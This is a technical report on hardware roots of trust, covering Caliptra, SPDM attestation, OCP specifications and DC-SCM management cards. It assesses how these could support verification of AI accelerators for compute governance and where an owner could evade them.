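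The vendor and the owner can each sign firmware with the same pair of methods, or replace ML-DSA with LMS, an older quantum-resistant scheme. Each LMS key can make only 32,768 signatures with Caliptra's settings, and the vendor can have 32 keys. ML-DSA has no such limit, but its signatures are 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for the elliptic-curve method. Adams Bridge, the accelerator for the new cryptography, uses 521,368 gates by Kelly's count, nearly a third of the total.

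### Passive mode: recording what the host chip reports

Caliptra has two modes. In passive mode, the only mode in the 1.x versions, the host chip boots itself and Caliptra records the boot measurements.

At power-on, the host chip's ROM and Caliptra's ROM start together. The host ROM waits until Caliptra signals it is ready, then fetches the first firmware. If this is Caliptra's own firmware, the host ROM passes it to Caliptra, which checks, measures and starts it. If it is firmware for the host chip, the host ROM hashes it and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it. Each later stage fetches the next stage's firmware, checks it and stores its hash in Caliptra before starting it. Once Caliptra's runtime firmware is running, it can sign reports of the stored hashes.

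Until Caliptra's firmware starts, its ROM has room for only eight measurements. If a chip needs to load a ninth piece of sensitive code or settings before then, CHIPS Alliance requires it to disable attestation until the next cold start, because a report with a missing measurement could hide whatever the ninth piece did. Chip designers can avoid the problem by loading Caliptra's firmware early.

In this mode, Caliptra accepts the host chip's measurements without verifying them. It does not read the host's firmware, so it would record a false hash as if it were true. CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements from the host chip as a threat but gives no mitigation.

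The chain of measurements limits how far later firmware can falsify a report. Suppose an accelerator's second firmware stage has a flaw that lets an attacker run altered code as the third stage while reporting the approved hash. The first stage has already recorded the hash of the flawed second stage, so a verifier who knows about the flaw can reject the report. But the verifier cannot detect an undisclosed flaw this way, or a host ROM that the manufacturer designed to give false measurements.

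Caliptra depends on the host chip in other ways too. The host supplies many of Caliptra's fuse values and signals whether the chip is in a debugging state. In passive mode, the host may also supply the random numbers Caliptra uses, although CHIPS Alliance advises against this in finished products. Caliptra's signature therefore shows that a particular chip reported certain hashes. To conclude that the chip ran the firmware matching those hashes, a verifier must also trust how the manufacturer integrated Caliptra into the chip.

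### Subsystem mode: authorizing the firmware

Version 2.0 introduced subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also controls whether firmware may run. The subsystem adds a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit, to run the chip maker's startup code. Caliptra checks this unit's firmware, then authorizes the rest of the host chip's firmware through the unit.

The chip gets its firmware through streaming boot, an OCP method in which another part of the server, usually the BMC, sends the firmware at startup. The chip therefore doesn't need its own flash memory for that firmware. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the images can travel over I3C, a simple connection between chips, in pieces of up to 256 bytes.

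The BMC first sends Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra's ROM stores the whole image inside the chip, checks both signatures and starts the firmware. The BMC then sends a signed manifest that lists the approved hashes of the host chip's other firmware, and Caliptra checks the manifest's signature. The third image is the control unit's firmware. Caliptra writes it into memory that the control unit cannot yet access, hashes it there and compares the hash with the one in the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets an electrical signal that lets the control unit run the firmware.

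The control unit then fetches the remaining firmware, such as that for the processors that manage an accelerator's memory or power. It passes each image through Caliptra's hash engine and submits the resulting hash to Caliptra for authorization. A chip maker can wire the signal for each image so that the corresponding processor cannot run until Caliptra authorizes the image. If the host chip consists of several pieces of silicon in one package, the first piece can pass firmware on to the others in the same way.

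Caliptra hashes the firmware image after it arrives, so an image that an attacker altered on the connection between the BMC and the chip fails the check. Whoever controls the BMC can keep the accelerator from starting by withholding its firmware during streaming boot, but cannot get unapproved firmware past the check.

The guarantee is strongest for the control unit, whose memory and start signal are part of the standard subsystem. Outside that subsystem, each chip maker designs its own connections, and CHIPS Alliance only recommends how to make them. A chip maker could let a processor run before approval and still say the chip contains Caliptra.

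Passive mode can provide a weaker form of authorization. With version 1.2 firmware, the host chip can use Caliptra to check whether an image's hash is on a signed list and then record the measurement, but the host chip still has to act on the result of the check.

### Updates without a restart

Cloud companies want to fix firmware without interrupting customers' work, so Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the host chip keeps running. After such an update, the current firmware version alone doesn't show which versions ran before it. Suppose one chip moves from version A directly to version C, while another moves from A to B and then to C. Both chips now report version C, but if B had a security hole, an attacker might have altered the second chip while B was running.

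Caliptra closes the gap by keeping a cumulative record of firmware updates. At each update, it hashes the old record together with the new firmware's hash. Updating from firmware A to B to C therefore gives a different value from updating directly from A to C. The verifier receives a log of the updates, repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the record. The log needs no protection because any change to it would produce a mismatch. Even if B was malicious, it could not erase the evidence that it had run.

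CHIPS Alliance's design also keeps a measurement history and a restart count for each part of the host chip's other firmware. These records last only until the next cold start. A company could cut the power, run an accelerator on different firmware for a week, then cut the power again and restart with the version it had previously reported. The final report would not show the week in between, so a verifier would have to request reports often enough to notice the interruption.

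### Debugging and physical attacks

Engineers sometimes need to open a chip's debug port to find a fault. An open port could also expose secrets or let someone alter running code, so Caliptra erases its keys before the port opens and replaces the fused secret with a publicly known test value. The chip then cannot sign with its real identity until the port is locked and the chip is restarted from cold. The host chip must put Caliptra into this debug state whenever the host's own debugging functions open. If the chip maker implements this link incorrectly, someone could alter the host chip while Caliptra continues to sign normal reports.

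Caliptra's threat model is broader than the one OCP uses for whole servers. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker can physically reach every external pin and connector of the chip. The attacker may measure power use, radio emissions or sound to infer a secret. They may disturb the voltage, apply electromagnetic pulses, pour liquid nitrogen over the package or heat it above 100 degrees Celsius to make the chip skip a check. For Caliptra's most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance also assumes that the attacker controls all the replaceable code in the host chip, including Caliptra's own firmware.

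Attacks that open the chip's package are out of scope. Once it is open, a well-equipped laboratory can photograph the circuits, probe them or rewire them with a focused ion beam. CHIPS Alliance still wants chip makers to shield the fuses so that reading them destroys the chip. Its priority is to stop attackers from extracting the fuses' contents while leaving the chip working, because they could then impersonate a chip in active use without anyone noticing.

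Whether extracting the keys destroys the chip matters even more for a governance rule. An owner who extracted an accelerator's keys without damaging it could run any workload on modified firmware while a separate program used the keys to sign reports of approved firmware. If extraction destroys the chip, the owner loses an accelerator for every set of keys, and that accelerator can no longer run the workloads the false reports would have hidden. Each chip has its own secret, so extracting one chip's keys does not expose those of other chips.

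CHIPS Alliance notes that an attacker in the supply chain has "essentially unlimited time" to work on a chip. An owner has just as much time, and also has thousands of identical chips to practice on. An accelerator's resistance to physical attack depends largely on its maker, because countermeasures vary with each chip's design and the threat model strongly recommends but does not require those against fault injection and power analysis. A regulator therefore cannot judge from Caliptra's presence alone how much a determined owner would have to spend to defeat it.

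### Which chips contain Caliptra

The clearest evidence of Caliptra's adoption comes from management chips. Axiado, whose control card fits Jabil's modular servers, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit, a chip that manages and protects a server. In this chip, Caliptra measures the firmware of Axiado's security block, which handles updates and recovery. Axiado also showed the chip working with servers based on AMD's Genoa and Turin generations of EPYC processors. This shows that the parts can work together, but it doesn't establish that the EPYC processors contain Caliptra.

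ASPEED's AST2700 BMC includes Caliptra, according to ServeTheHome, which photographed the chip on a DC-SCM card. Boot code for the AST2700 from the emulator project QEMU also handles Caliptra manifests. In May 2026, Lattice (2026) said that the AST1840, a management chip it developed with ASPEED, has a root of trust based on Caliptra 2.x.

There is much less public evidence of Caliptra in main processors and accelerators. As of late 2026, none of the four founding companies appears to have publicly identified a shipping processor or accelerator that contains it. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no product. AMD advertises a hardware root of trust in its EPYC 9006 processors, but that description would fit many designs besides Caliptra. Microsoft designs its own Maia accelerators and Cobalt processors, and Kelly lists Caliptra as part of Azure's security architecture.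 But the chip Kelly describes as present in all new Azure servers is the Integrated HSM, a different product.

Some chips may contain Caliptra without their makers saying so, since companies rarely publish the internal design of their security hardware. Membership in the project is weak evidence of whether a company's chips contain it. CHIPS Alliance counts the chip companies Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux in the Caliptra community, but a company can contribute for years before it sells a chip that contains Caliptra, or may never sell one.

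This pattern of adoption complicates governance. A Caliptra block in a BMC identifies the BMC and measures its firmware, but it does not directly identify or measure the accelerators. If the BMC is on a removable card, removing the card also removes that identity from the server. A regulator who wants evidence from an accelerator needs a root of trust in that accelerator, whether Caliptra or the manufacturer's own design.

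Owners of existing accelerators cannot add Caliptra to them. Its logic is part of the silicon, it needs direct connections to the host chip's startup circuits, and the manufacturer has to program the secret and certify the identity key. A firmware update could imitate some of its functions, but it would depend on whatever root of trust the chip already had.

Chips that already contain Caliptra can be changed more through firmware updates. CHIPS Alliance lists version 1.2 firmware as compatible with version 1.0 hardware and ROM, so an update can add manifest-based authorization to a chip made before that function existed. An update cannot turn the same chip into a version 2.0 subsystem, which needs additional circuits. Any further function would have to fit within the existing hardware, and both the chip maker and the owner would have to sign the firmware that adds it.

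## How components prove their state to the platform and to a remote verifier

A component root of trust such as Caliptra can sign a report of its chip's firmware. But a server contains chips from many manufacturers, so the platform root of trust and any verifier outside the server need a common way to request and check these reports. The main standard for this is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from DMTF, an industry body for server-management standards. ISO/IEC published SPDM as an international standard in February 2026, under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

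SPDM defines the messages but not the connection that carries them. Inside a server, they can travel over the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which runs over simple management buses or over PCI Express, the high-speed connection to add-in cards. DMTF's open-source SPDM implementation, *libspdm*, also supports storage connections and TCP, a standard internet transport.

### From the first request to signed measurements

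Suppose the platform root of trust wants to check an accelerator. Under DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a full check runs in this order:

| Request from the platform | Answer from the accelerator | What the platform learns |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | The SPDM versions it supports | Which version both can use |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | Its optional functions | Whether it can sign challenges and measurements |
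| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | The algorithms it selects | How to check its signatures |
| GET_DIGESTS | Hashes of its certificate chains | Whether the platform has already checked these certificates |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain | Which manufacturer certified the key, and usually for which chip |
| CHALLENGE, with a random number | A signature over the exchange so far | That the accelerator holds the private key for the certificate |
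| GET_MEASUREMENTS, with a random number | Signed hashes of its firmware and settings | That the holder of the key reported these values |

The answers before the challenge are unsigned, so they prove nothing on their own. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) warns that an attacker could replay old certificate hashes. Certificates are also public, so a fake device could present a copy of a genuine accelerator's certificate chain, but it would fail the challenge because it doesn't have the private key. The signature also covers the earlier messages, so it would reveal any changes made to them in transit, such as one that makes the two chips choose a weaker algorithm.

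The random number, called a nonce, shows that the signed report is new. Without it, an attacker could record a report while the accelerator ran approved firmware, then replay it after loading different firmware.

A device's report should also reflect some past events. DMTF recommends that if someone opens a device's debug port, the device report a changed measurement until it restarts, even if the port is closed before anyone requests the measurement.

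### What OCP adds to SPDM

Many of these steps are optional in SPDM, but *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) requires OCP devices, at minimum, to supply certificates, answer challenges and always return fresh measurements. Its summary also calls for signed measurements, but its detailed list of SPDM functions only recommends that devices support them ("should"). A regulator would need to make signatures mandatory, because whoever controlled the BMC could rewrite an unsigned measurement on its way out of the server.

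The measurements must cover everything that affects the device's security, including code and settings. They must leave out data that changes often and has no effect on security, because including it would cause constant false alarms for the verifier.

The platform can check a device before letting it exchange data with the rest of the server. To do this, the platform holds the device's PCI Express connection in reset while the device starts its own firmware and answers over a separate management connection. Palmer recommends that devices be able to describe their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power. The platform can instead let every device start normally and keep the whole server out of service until the checks finish.

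The platform verifies each device's certificates and signatures. It can record the results in an inventory and then compare the inventory with a list of expected devices. If a device fails, the platform can still admit it, or it can restrict, repair, exclude or disable it. OCP leaves this choice to whoever implements the specification, along with who may request attestations and whether to admit devices that cannot attest. A server could therefore follow the specification and still run an accelerator whose firmware failed the check, so a governance rule would have to specify these choices.

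Caliptra loses its own records when the power is cut, but the specification lets a device keep a permanent count of its starts and include it in each report. If the count rises from 40 to 42 while the company declares only one restart, the verifier knows the company left out a start. But the counter is optional, and Palmer warns that some devices restart by themselves in certain power states, so an unexpected jump doesn't prove cheating.

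### Evidence and reference values

A verifier that handles many kinds of device needs their reports in one format. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines one, based on a signed token from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Every token must contain the nonce, the device's debug status, the measurements and an identifier for the format. For each piece of firmware, the measurements can include its name, version, security version number and hash, and the cumulative record of updates since the last cold start. Optional entries include the device's uptime, its number of starts and a link to the values the verifier should expect.

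These expected values are called reference values. The verifier usually receives them in a signed file called a Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which has the same structure as the measurements in the token. In the process described in OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, the verifier follows the link in the token to the manifest and checks its signature. The verifier then compares each measurement with its reference value, checks that the security version is high enough and applies its own policy.

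For example, a manufacturer might list the hashes for versions 11 and 12 of its accelerator firmware, while the verifier's policy requires at least security version 12. An accelerator that reports version 11 would fail, even though its firmware is genuine and its hash is listed. A matching hash shows only that the firmware is on the list. Independent audits are needed to check whether the firmware does what its maker claims.

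SPDM does not specify where reference values come from. In OpenPRoT's design, hardware vendors and the companies that assemble servers are expected to supply them, along with the OpenPRoT project for its own firmware. The organization that builds the firmware is the natural supplier because it knows the hash of each release before anyone installs it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of the company's network chips and the NVLink 6 switch, which links accelerators. The attestation it describes is based on OCP's guidelines but uses SPDM 1.1. The 2023 OCP specification requires version 1.2 or later.

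A regulator could get reference values for an accelerator from its manufacturer without involving the owner. This is harder for the BMC, because some large cloud companies build their own BMC firmware. Such a company would supply both the firmware and its reference hashes, so the regulator would have to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces an image matching one of those hashes.

### Measuring BMC firmware by package

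BMC firmware normally ships as a single signed image, so one hash covers everything from the startup code to the web interface. If the owner fixes a bug in the web interface, the hash changes, and a regulator that had approved the old image would have to review the new one.

Engineers from Microsoft and the company KonaSense have proposed measuring each software package in the image separately. CHIPS Alliance published a summary of their proposal in August 2026, ahead of a talk at OCP's October summit. Each package gets an entry in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The build process also combines the packages' hashes into a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the two below it. With four packages whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and H as the hash function:

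h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The root hash is tied to the image's boot signature, and the server records that hash in its TPM. To prove that package 3 is in the image, the server supplies only h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier already knows the approved value of h₃, so it can compute h₃₄, then the root hash, and compare the result with the recorded one. For an image with 1,000 packages, a proof needs at most 10 hashes.

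If package 3 reports the accelerators' power draw, a regulator could confirm that the approved version is installed while the owner updates other packages freely. But proof that the reporting program is installed doesn't show that it is running. Other packages with enough privileges could stop it or give it false readings, so the regulator would have to review those packages too.

### Passing the evidence to a remote verifier

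The platform root of trust can now report to a verifier outside the server. The Open Compute Project's 2021 overview treated this step as out of scope and left customers to use a TPM or a similarly secure method.

The platform root of trust could send only its conclusion, such as "all eight accelerators passed", but the remote verifier would then have to trust the platform's evaluation and its reference values. Forwarding the accelerators' original signed answers is safer, since the platform cannot alter them without invalidating the signatures. The nonce should also come from the remote verifier. If the platform generated it, the remote verifier could not tell how recently an accelerator had signed its answer.

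Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a working system of this kind. For each machine, Google signs a policy that lists every root of trust in it, along with each chip's unique identity, position in the machine, expected firmware and expected measurements. Before assigning work to a machine, the verifier sends it fresh nonces. The BMC only relays the nonces and the signed answers.

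If the answers match the policy, the machine receives short-lived credentials that let its jobs use Google's networked services. If they don't, Google keeps customer work off the machine and tries to reinstall its software automatically. According to Google, most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, and a rollout stops automatically if it causes a rising number of failures. A regulator would likely also find that most failures are accidental, and would need a way to distinguish them from the rare cases of cheating.

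Open-source software for the BMC's part in this process is less mature. *SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing* (Beihl, 2026) reports emulator tests of SPDM in OpenBMC, a widely shared BMC firmware project. The software initially passed none of 13 tests. After Beihl wrote six small patches, it passed all 17 tests in an expanded set. The patches were not yet part of OpenBMC in April 2026.

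### Who may install identity certificates

An SPDM device can store certificate chains in up to eight numbered slots. The manufacturer fills slot 0, and DMTF says this must happen in a trusted environment such as a secured factory. The other slots can hold certificates from the owner or someone else.

The Open Compute Project points out that owners who issue their own certificates can check devices from many manufacturers against one authority. Devices already enrolled also remain trustworthy if someone later steals a manufacturer's signing key.

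Before certifying a device's key, the owner needs to know that the key belongs to the device. In the ordinary SPDM procedure, the device sends a certificate request signed only with the new key. This proves that the sender holds the key, but an attacker could have generated it on a laptop. OCP's work on device identity provisioning addresses this with an "attested" request. The owner first checks the device using the manufacturer's certificate, then sends a nonce and names the key it wants to certify. The device returns the new public key in a token signed with a key that the owner already trusts. The token also lists what the new key depends on, such as the owner's fuse values or the first firmware stage.

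CHIPS Alliance reports that devices can already use this method through SPDM's vendor-defined messages and that OCP hopes SPDM 1.5 will include it. The work is still incomplete. In January 2026, OCP's draft had placeholders for how to discover a device's keys and the details of installing a certificate.

The device must also restrict whose certificates it accepts. A specification released in December 2025 lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use a protected function (DMTF, 2025). CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies this specification to Caliptra. By default, certificate slot 0 belongs to the manufacturer and nobody can change it, slot 2 belongs to the owner, and slot 3 belongs to a tenant (a customer who rents the machine). Slot 1 is unused. The owner and the tenant each use a separate credential to install certificates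 in their own slot.

A regulator could use slot 1, but Caliptra's firmware would first need a fourth credential and rules for using it. The regulator could then certify a key that depends on the accelerator's firmware. The certificate would stop working if the owner changed that firmware, but would work again once the old firmware was restored. The regulator would therefore still need a way to revoke the certificate permanently, which OCP's draft does not cover.

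A regulator without a slot could also rely on the manufacturer's certificate. DMTF notes that a device answers any correctly formed challenge, so the regulator would need only a connection to the device and the manufacturer's public key. The regulator would depend on the manufacturer to keep its signing key safe for as long as the chips remained in use.

### What a valid attestation proves

If all the signatures and hashes are correct, the verifier knows which firmware the chip reported and that a key certified for that particular chip signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. Both conclusions assume that the key has never left the chip. DMTF warns that an attacker with physical access could request signatures repeatedly, measure the chip while it signs, and try to extract the key. SPDM leaves protection against this to the chip maker.

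A valid attestation does not show where the chip is. OCP's standard token has no entry for location, and an entry supplied by the owner's software would prove little. A company could put a BMC in an approved data center and have it forward challenges to an accelerator in another country, which would return genuine answers.

A verifier could limit how far away a device might be by timing its answers, but SPDM is poorly suited to this because devices may take a long time to sign and can ask the requester to wait. If signing takes between 10 and 15 milliseconds, the verifier can safely subtract only 10. The remaining five milliseconds might be travel time, which adds 750 kilometers to the possible distance. A location check would need a faster response or a much more predictable signing time.

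The attestation doesn't identify which server the chip is in either. Google can detect an accelerator in the wrong machine because its policy lists which chips belong in which machine, based on Google's own assembly and repair records. A company that wanted to mislead a regulator could change its records to match whatever it had installed.

The report also does not show what the accelerator is computing. The same approved firmware can run a permitted weather model or a forbidden training job. DMTF designed the measurement messages for data that stays the same unless a user changes it, and gives fan speed as an example of data the messages do not handle. An accelerator's power draw and level of use also change constantly, so the messages are not designed for them either.

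OCP's token could carry data such as a count of the operations an accelerator has performed. It has room for up to five custom entries, with a recommended limit of 100 bytes each, and a count as high as 10²⁶ would fit in 11 bytes. Producing a count that the owner cannot falsify is the hard part. The signature would protect the number once it was in the token, but the accelerator would still need a reliable counter.

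Attestation covers only the chips that a verifier challenges. Suppose a company declares 10,000 accelerators and all of them pass every check. It could have another 2,000 in a different building that no verifier ever challenges. The inventory in OCP's specification does not solve this problem, because the platform can list only the devices it finds in its own server.

Manufacturers' records are a better starting point. Palmer calls for audits of how many identity certificates each manufacturer's authority signs, which would give a regulator a count of chips made. The regulator could compare this count with the number of chips that report to it and ask what happened to the rest. Attestation could not show whether a missing chip had been destroyed or was in secret use, so the regulator would need sales records and inspections.

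### A verifier chosen by a regulator

Google runs its verifier to check its own machines, so Google would gain nothing by deceiving the verifier. A regulator's verifier could use the same messages and signatures, but it would have to work even if the machines' owner wanted it to fail.

Enrollment would have to change first. Google, as the owner, decides which chips belong to its fleet and what they should report. A regulator would need its own register of chip identities, updated whenever a chip was sold, moved or scrapped. Preferably, manufacturers would supply the identities at the time of sale. The regulator would also need reference values that the owner could not edit. For chips already in use, an inspector could challenge each accelerator in person and record which server contained it, but the record would be reliable only until someone moved the chip.

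Network access is mostly a security problem, since the data involved is small. A regulator that challenged 100,000 accelerators once an hour would send about 28 challenges a second. Even if every token sent in reply reached OCP's limit of 64 kilobytes, the replies would total only 6.4 gigabytes an hour. But the challenges have to reach each server's management network, where an intruder could do great damage.

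A gateway run by the owner could reduce this risk by letting through only requests for certificates, challenges and measurements. The owner could not forge the accelerators' answers at the gateway, but could delay or block them. The rule would have to treat prolonged silence as a failure, with some allowance for outages and repairs. Google can respond to a failure by withholding work from the machine. A regulator does not control the owner's jobs, so it would need legal penalties or a license that the accelerator checks before it runs.

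Privacy matters less when owners check their own machines, and the OCP specification reflects this. Palmer states that anonymity is not a concern when a device uses its identity key. If a regulator ran the verifier, the same permanent key would let officials track a chip through every resale. The attestation reports would also show which companies had failed to install security updates, which would make the regulator's database valuable to attackers. Regular reports could reveal when a company expanded its fleet or took machines out of service.

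One remedy is to have one organization check the evidence and another act on the result, a division that OpenPRoT's design already includes. An independent verifier could examine the full reports and tell the regulator only how many registered accelerators had passed, failed or not responded. The regulator would learn less about each company's operations, but both the regulator and the company would have to trust the verifier. The verifier would also need to keep enough evidence for someone to investigate a disputed failure.

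## DC-SCM: management and security on a removable card

A remote verifier usually reaches a server through its BMC. In many newer servers, the BMC has moved from the motherboard to a removable control card, which also holds the platform root of trust and the flash chips that store the server's firmware. The card follows an OCP standard called the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). It plugs into the host board (called the Host Processor Module in the standards), which holds the main processors and memory.

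How much such a card would simplify a governance retrofit depends on what the card controls and on whether one maker's card can replace another's.

### Why buyers moved management off the motherboard

Server makers traditionally put the BMC on the same large circuit board as the main processors. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) explains that faster processors made this expensive. Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites, was planning servers whose processors had PCI Express links running at 32 billion transfers a second. The BMC's link ran at only 5 billion. The faster signals need expensive board material and many layers of wiring. Cloudflare's motherboard needed at least 14 layers, but 8 or 10 were enough for the BMC and its circuits. Moving them to a card made the motherboard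 smaller and let Cloudflare use cheaper material for the card.

The split also lets a company upgrade management and computing separately. It can keep the same card design when it moves to new processors. It can also replace the card to improve security without redesigning the host board, and a governance retrofit would use the card this way.

Buyers also wanted to stop rewriting software. BMCs used to be proprietary chips that needed custom software for every new server platform, according to Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA+SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025). Antmicro, an engineering company that designs open hardware, says this slowed development and tied buyers to their vendors. With a standard card, Cloudflare can maintain one BMC firmware image for several server models. The firmware reads the server's product information and loads the matching hardware description. A regulator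 that had to review BMC firmware would also have fewer images to examine.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Electronic Design lists Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as companies adopting DC-SCM. By 2021, version 1.0 existed and engineers were drafting the connector for version 2.0. The change log in *DC-SCI Pin Definition* shows how they accommodated several companies' requests on one connector. They added a USB option at the request of the server maker HPE, rearranged pins for IBM, and gave four pins a third possible function because one company wanted a "very atypical" arrangement.

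Version 2.0 followed in July 2022. Its main addition was the LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI), which sends many slow signals over a few wires. Version 2.1 came out in June 2023, according to the Open Compute Project's *08/16/23 DC-MHS Public Meeting* (2023). That version added two vertical card shapes and more pin options for host boards that contain two separate servers. The Open Compute Project's *Server* page lists version 2.2 as the current specification, and a separate group is working on version 3.0.

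DC-SCM belongs to a family of modular server standards, the Data Center Modular Hardware System (DC-MHS). The companies behind DC-MHS signed an agreement in January 2022, and OCP approved their first six specifications that November. Two set the shapes of host boards, one for boards as wide as the server and one for narrower ones. The others cover power supplies, power distribution, connections to peripherals and the low-speed signals that accompany those connections. The Open Compute Project's *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023), slides from the project's first public meeting, treats DC-SCM as a "partner specification" that DC-MHS designs rely on.

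The card standard still has its own contributor agreement and governance, according to the Open Compute Project's *Modular Hardware System*. A governance requirement affecting both the card and the host board might therefore need support from two groups.

### What the card contains

Lenovo and Cloudflare published a detailed card design, Project Argus, through OCP in May 2023. The specification, *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang et al., 2023), shows how much of a server's control can fit on a board that uses less than 20 watts.

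The card's BMC is an ASPEED AST2600 with one gigabyte of memory. Its platform root of trust is a separate guard chip, the ASPEED AST1060. The card also holds the BMC firmware and the BIOS, which is the main processors' boot firmware, each with a fallback copy. A TPM sits on a small removable module fixed to the card with a tamper-resistant screw. A programmable logic chip passes power and reset signals to the host board.

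Besides flash traffic, the AST1060 filters traffic on the management buses that lead to the power supplies, drives and voltage regulators, so it can block unwanted commands from a compromised BMC. In principle, a similar filter could stop an owner from reconfiguring a power sensor on one of those buses, provided someone else controlled the filter's rules.

The card's outer edge has a network port for the BMC, a video output, USB ports and a power button. The BMC can also communicate through the host board's network card. To stop a reporting function on the BMC from contacting a regulator, an operator would therefore have to block both routes, which would be easy for anyone who runs the data center's network.

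### What crosses the connector

The card plugs in through an edge connector with 168 contacts. The connections that matter most for control on the Argus card are:

| Connection | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Standby power | Host board to card | Runs the card while the main processors are off |
| Standby enable | Card to host board | Turns on the host board's standby circuits |
| Standby ready | Host board to card | Confirms that those circuits have stable power |
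| Standby reset | Card to host board | Keeps the host board from starting |
| Flash bus | Both ways | Lets the main processors read their BIOS from the card |
| Debug lines | Both ways | Let the BMC program the host board's logic chips and, on some boards, debug the processors |
| Sensor and control buses | Both ways | Connect the BMC to temperature sensors, power supplies, voltage regulators and memory modules |
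| LTPI | Both ways | Carries many slow signals over eight contacts |

A server has dozens of on/off signals, such as "reset button pressed" or "power is stable", and giving each one its own contact would fill the connector. LTPI avoids this with a logic chip on each side of the connector. One chip reads its signals and sends them in turn over a fast serial link, and the other recreates them on its own pins. The link has four pairs of wires, with one pair for data and one for timing in each direction. Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) explains that the two chips select a common speed when the link starts, so a slower chip can work with a faster one.

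Argus reserves 40 positions in this stream, 16 of them for signals that must arrive quickly. Some positions are empty, and the others include a power-brake signal and a throttle signal, which servers use to reduce power draw fast. LTPI can also carry whole buses for sensors and serial consoles, but Argus gives these their own contacts.

The flash bus has the same weakness as the wiring around any guard chip, because the main processors read the BIOS across the connector after the root of trust has checked it. OCP publishes the function of every contact, and an attacker could insert an adapter at the connector to supply a different BIOS. If the adapter fits inside the chassis, the attacker doesn't need to cut or solder any wires.

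### From standby power to host power-on

When someone connects a server with an Argus card to mains power, the power supplies deliver standby power to the host board. An electronic fuse, which Nguyen and colleagues strongly encourage but do not require, passes this power to the card once a presence contact shows that the card is fully seated. The card then powers its own chips and the one small memory chip on the host board that holds the board's identity record, while the rest of the host board stays off.

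The root of trust starts first and verifies its own firmware, then the BMC's. If the main copy of the BMC's firmware fails verification, the root of trust checks the fallback copy. If either copy passes, it releases the BMC from reset. If both fail, the BMC does not start.

The root of trust checks the BIOS in the same way and then releases its own hold on the host board's reset line. The main processors still cannot start because they have no power.

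Meanwhile, the BMC boots far enough to read the identity record. The record lists the versions of DC-SCM and LTPI that the host board uses, then 32 bytes of details such as the board's type and ID. If the BMC doesn't recognize the record, the startup sequence stops. The BMC then sets the fans to 80 percent and runs in a basic mode that lets an operator connect remotely and install an update. This mode includes a command to turn on the host, so the stop seems intended to catch mismatched hardware rather than to act as a security lock.

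The identity record is also easy to forge because it has checksums to reveal accidental errors but no signature. Antmicro, which designs a test board for control cards, notes that a custom version of the board could mimic the functions of a host board. Argus allows the BMC to authenticate the host board cryptographically at this point, but does not require it.

If the host board is compatible, the card sends the standby-enable signal. After the host board turns on its standby circuits and signals that their power is stable, the card releases the standby reset. The host board's logic chip then prepares the main processors, which are still off.

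The last step begins with a request to turn on the host, for example from the power button. The BMC typically blocks this request until it has finished its security checks and attestations. Once the BMC allows the request, the host board's logic chip turns on the main power circuits in order, and the processors start from the BIOS on the card.

A governance function could use this last step by having the BMC withhold power until a remote verifier had accepted the server's attestation or issued a license. The BMC could also turn a server off again, because Argus lets the card withdraw the standby-enable signal and remove all power from the host board for any length of time. Nguyen and colleagues call this a virtual reseat and intend it for restarting a board as if someone had unplugged it. Removing the host board's power might not turn off accelerators on another board with its own power supply.

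This control has a gap because the signals that enable and reset the host board pass through the card's logic chip, and the root of trust does not check that chip's firmware. The logic chip has its own secure boot instead. A company that could sign new firmware for the logic chip might be able to turn on the host board without the BMC's permission. A regulator that relied on the power signal would therefore have to approve the firmware of the logic chip, the BMC and the root of trust.

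### Why cards are not fully interchangeable

OCP defines the management card by its connector and allows several shapes, according to OCP's *Hardware Management*. Makers choose the chips and write or buy the firmware, so cards differ considerably even within the same version of the standard.

*Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a card from Axiado that combines the BMC, root of trust and TPM in one chip. Argus uses a separate chip for each. Tahoe is also a vertical card and Argus a horizontal one, so they need different slots.

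The manufacturer Flex (2025) offers a DC-SCM 2.1 card with the same BMC and root of trust as Argus, though customers can choose a Lattice root of trust instead. Antmicro has published an open design with a general-purpose NXP processor as the BMC and a programmable Lattice chip as the root of trust. AIC's *DC-SCM* describes a card with ASPEED's newer AST2700 BMC and an optional root of trust. The Open Compute Project's *PEGATRON OCP DC-SCM 2.0* describes a card from the manufacturer Pegatron that OCP has officially recognized. Its TPM is optional, and the listing mentions no root of trust.

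| Card | Version | BMC | Platform root of trust | TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 2.0 | AST2600 | AST1060 | Removable module |
| Tahoe | 2.0 | Axiado AX3000 | Part of the AX3000 | Part of the AX3000 |
| Pegatron | 2.0 | AST2600 | Not listed | Optional module |
| Flex SCM202B | 2.1 | AST2600 | AST1060 or a Lattice chip | Separate module |
| AIC | 2.1 | AST2700 | Optional AST1060 or AST1080 | Not listed |
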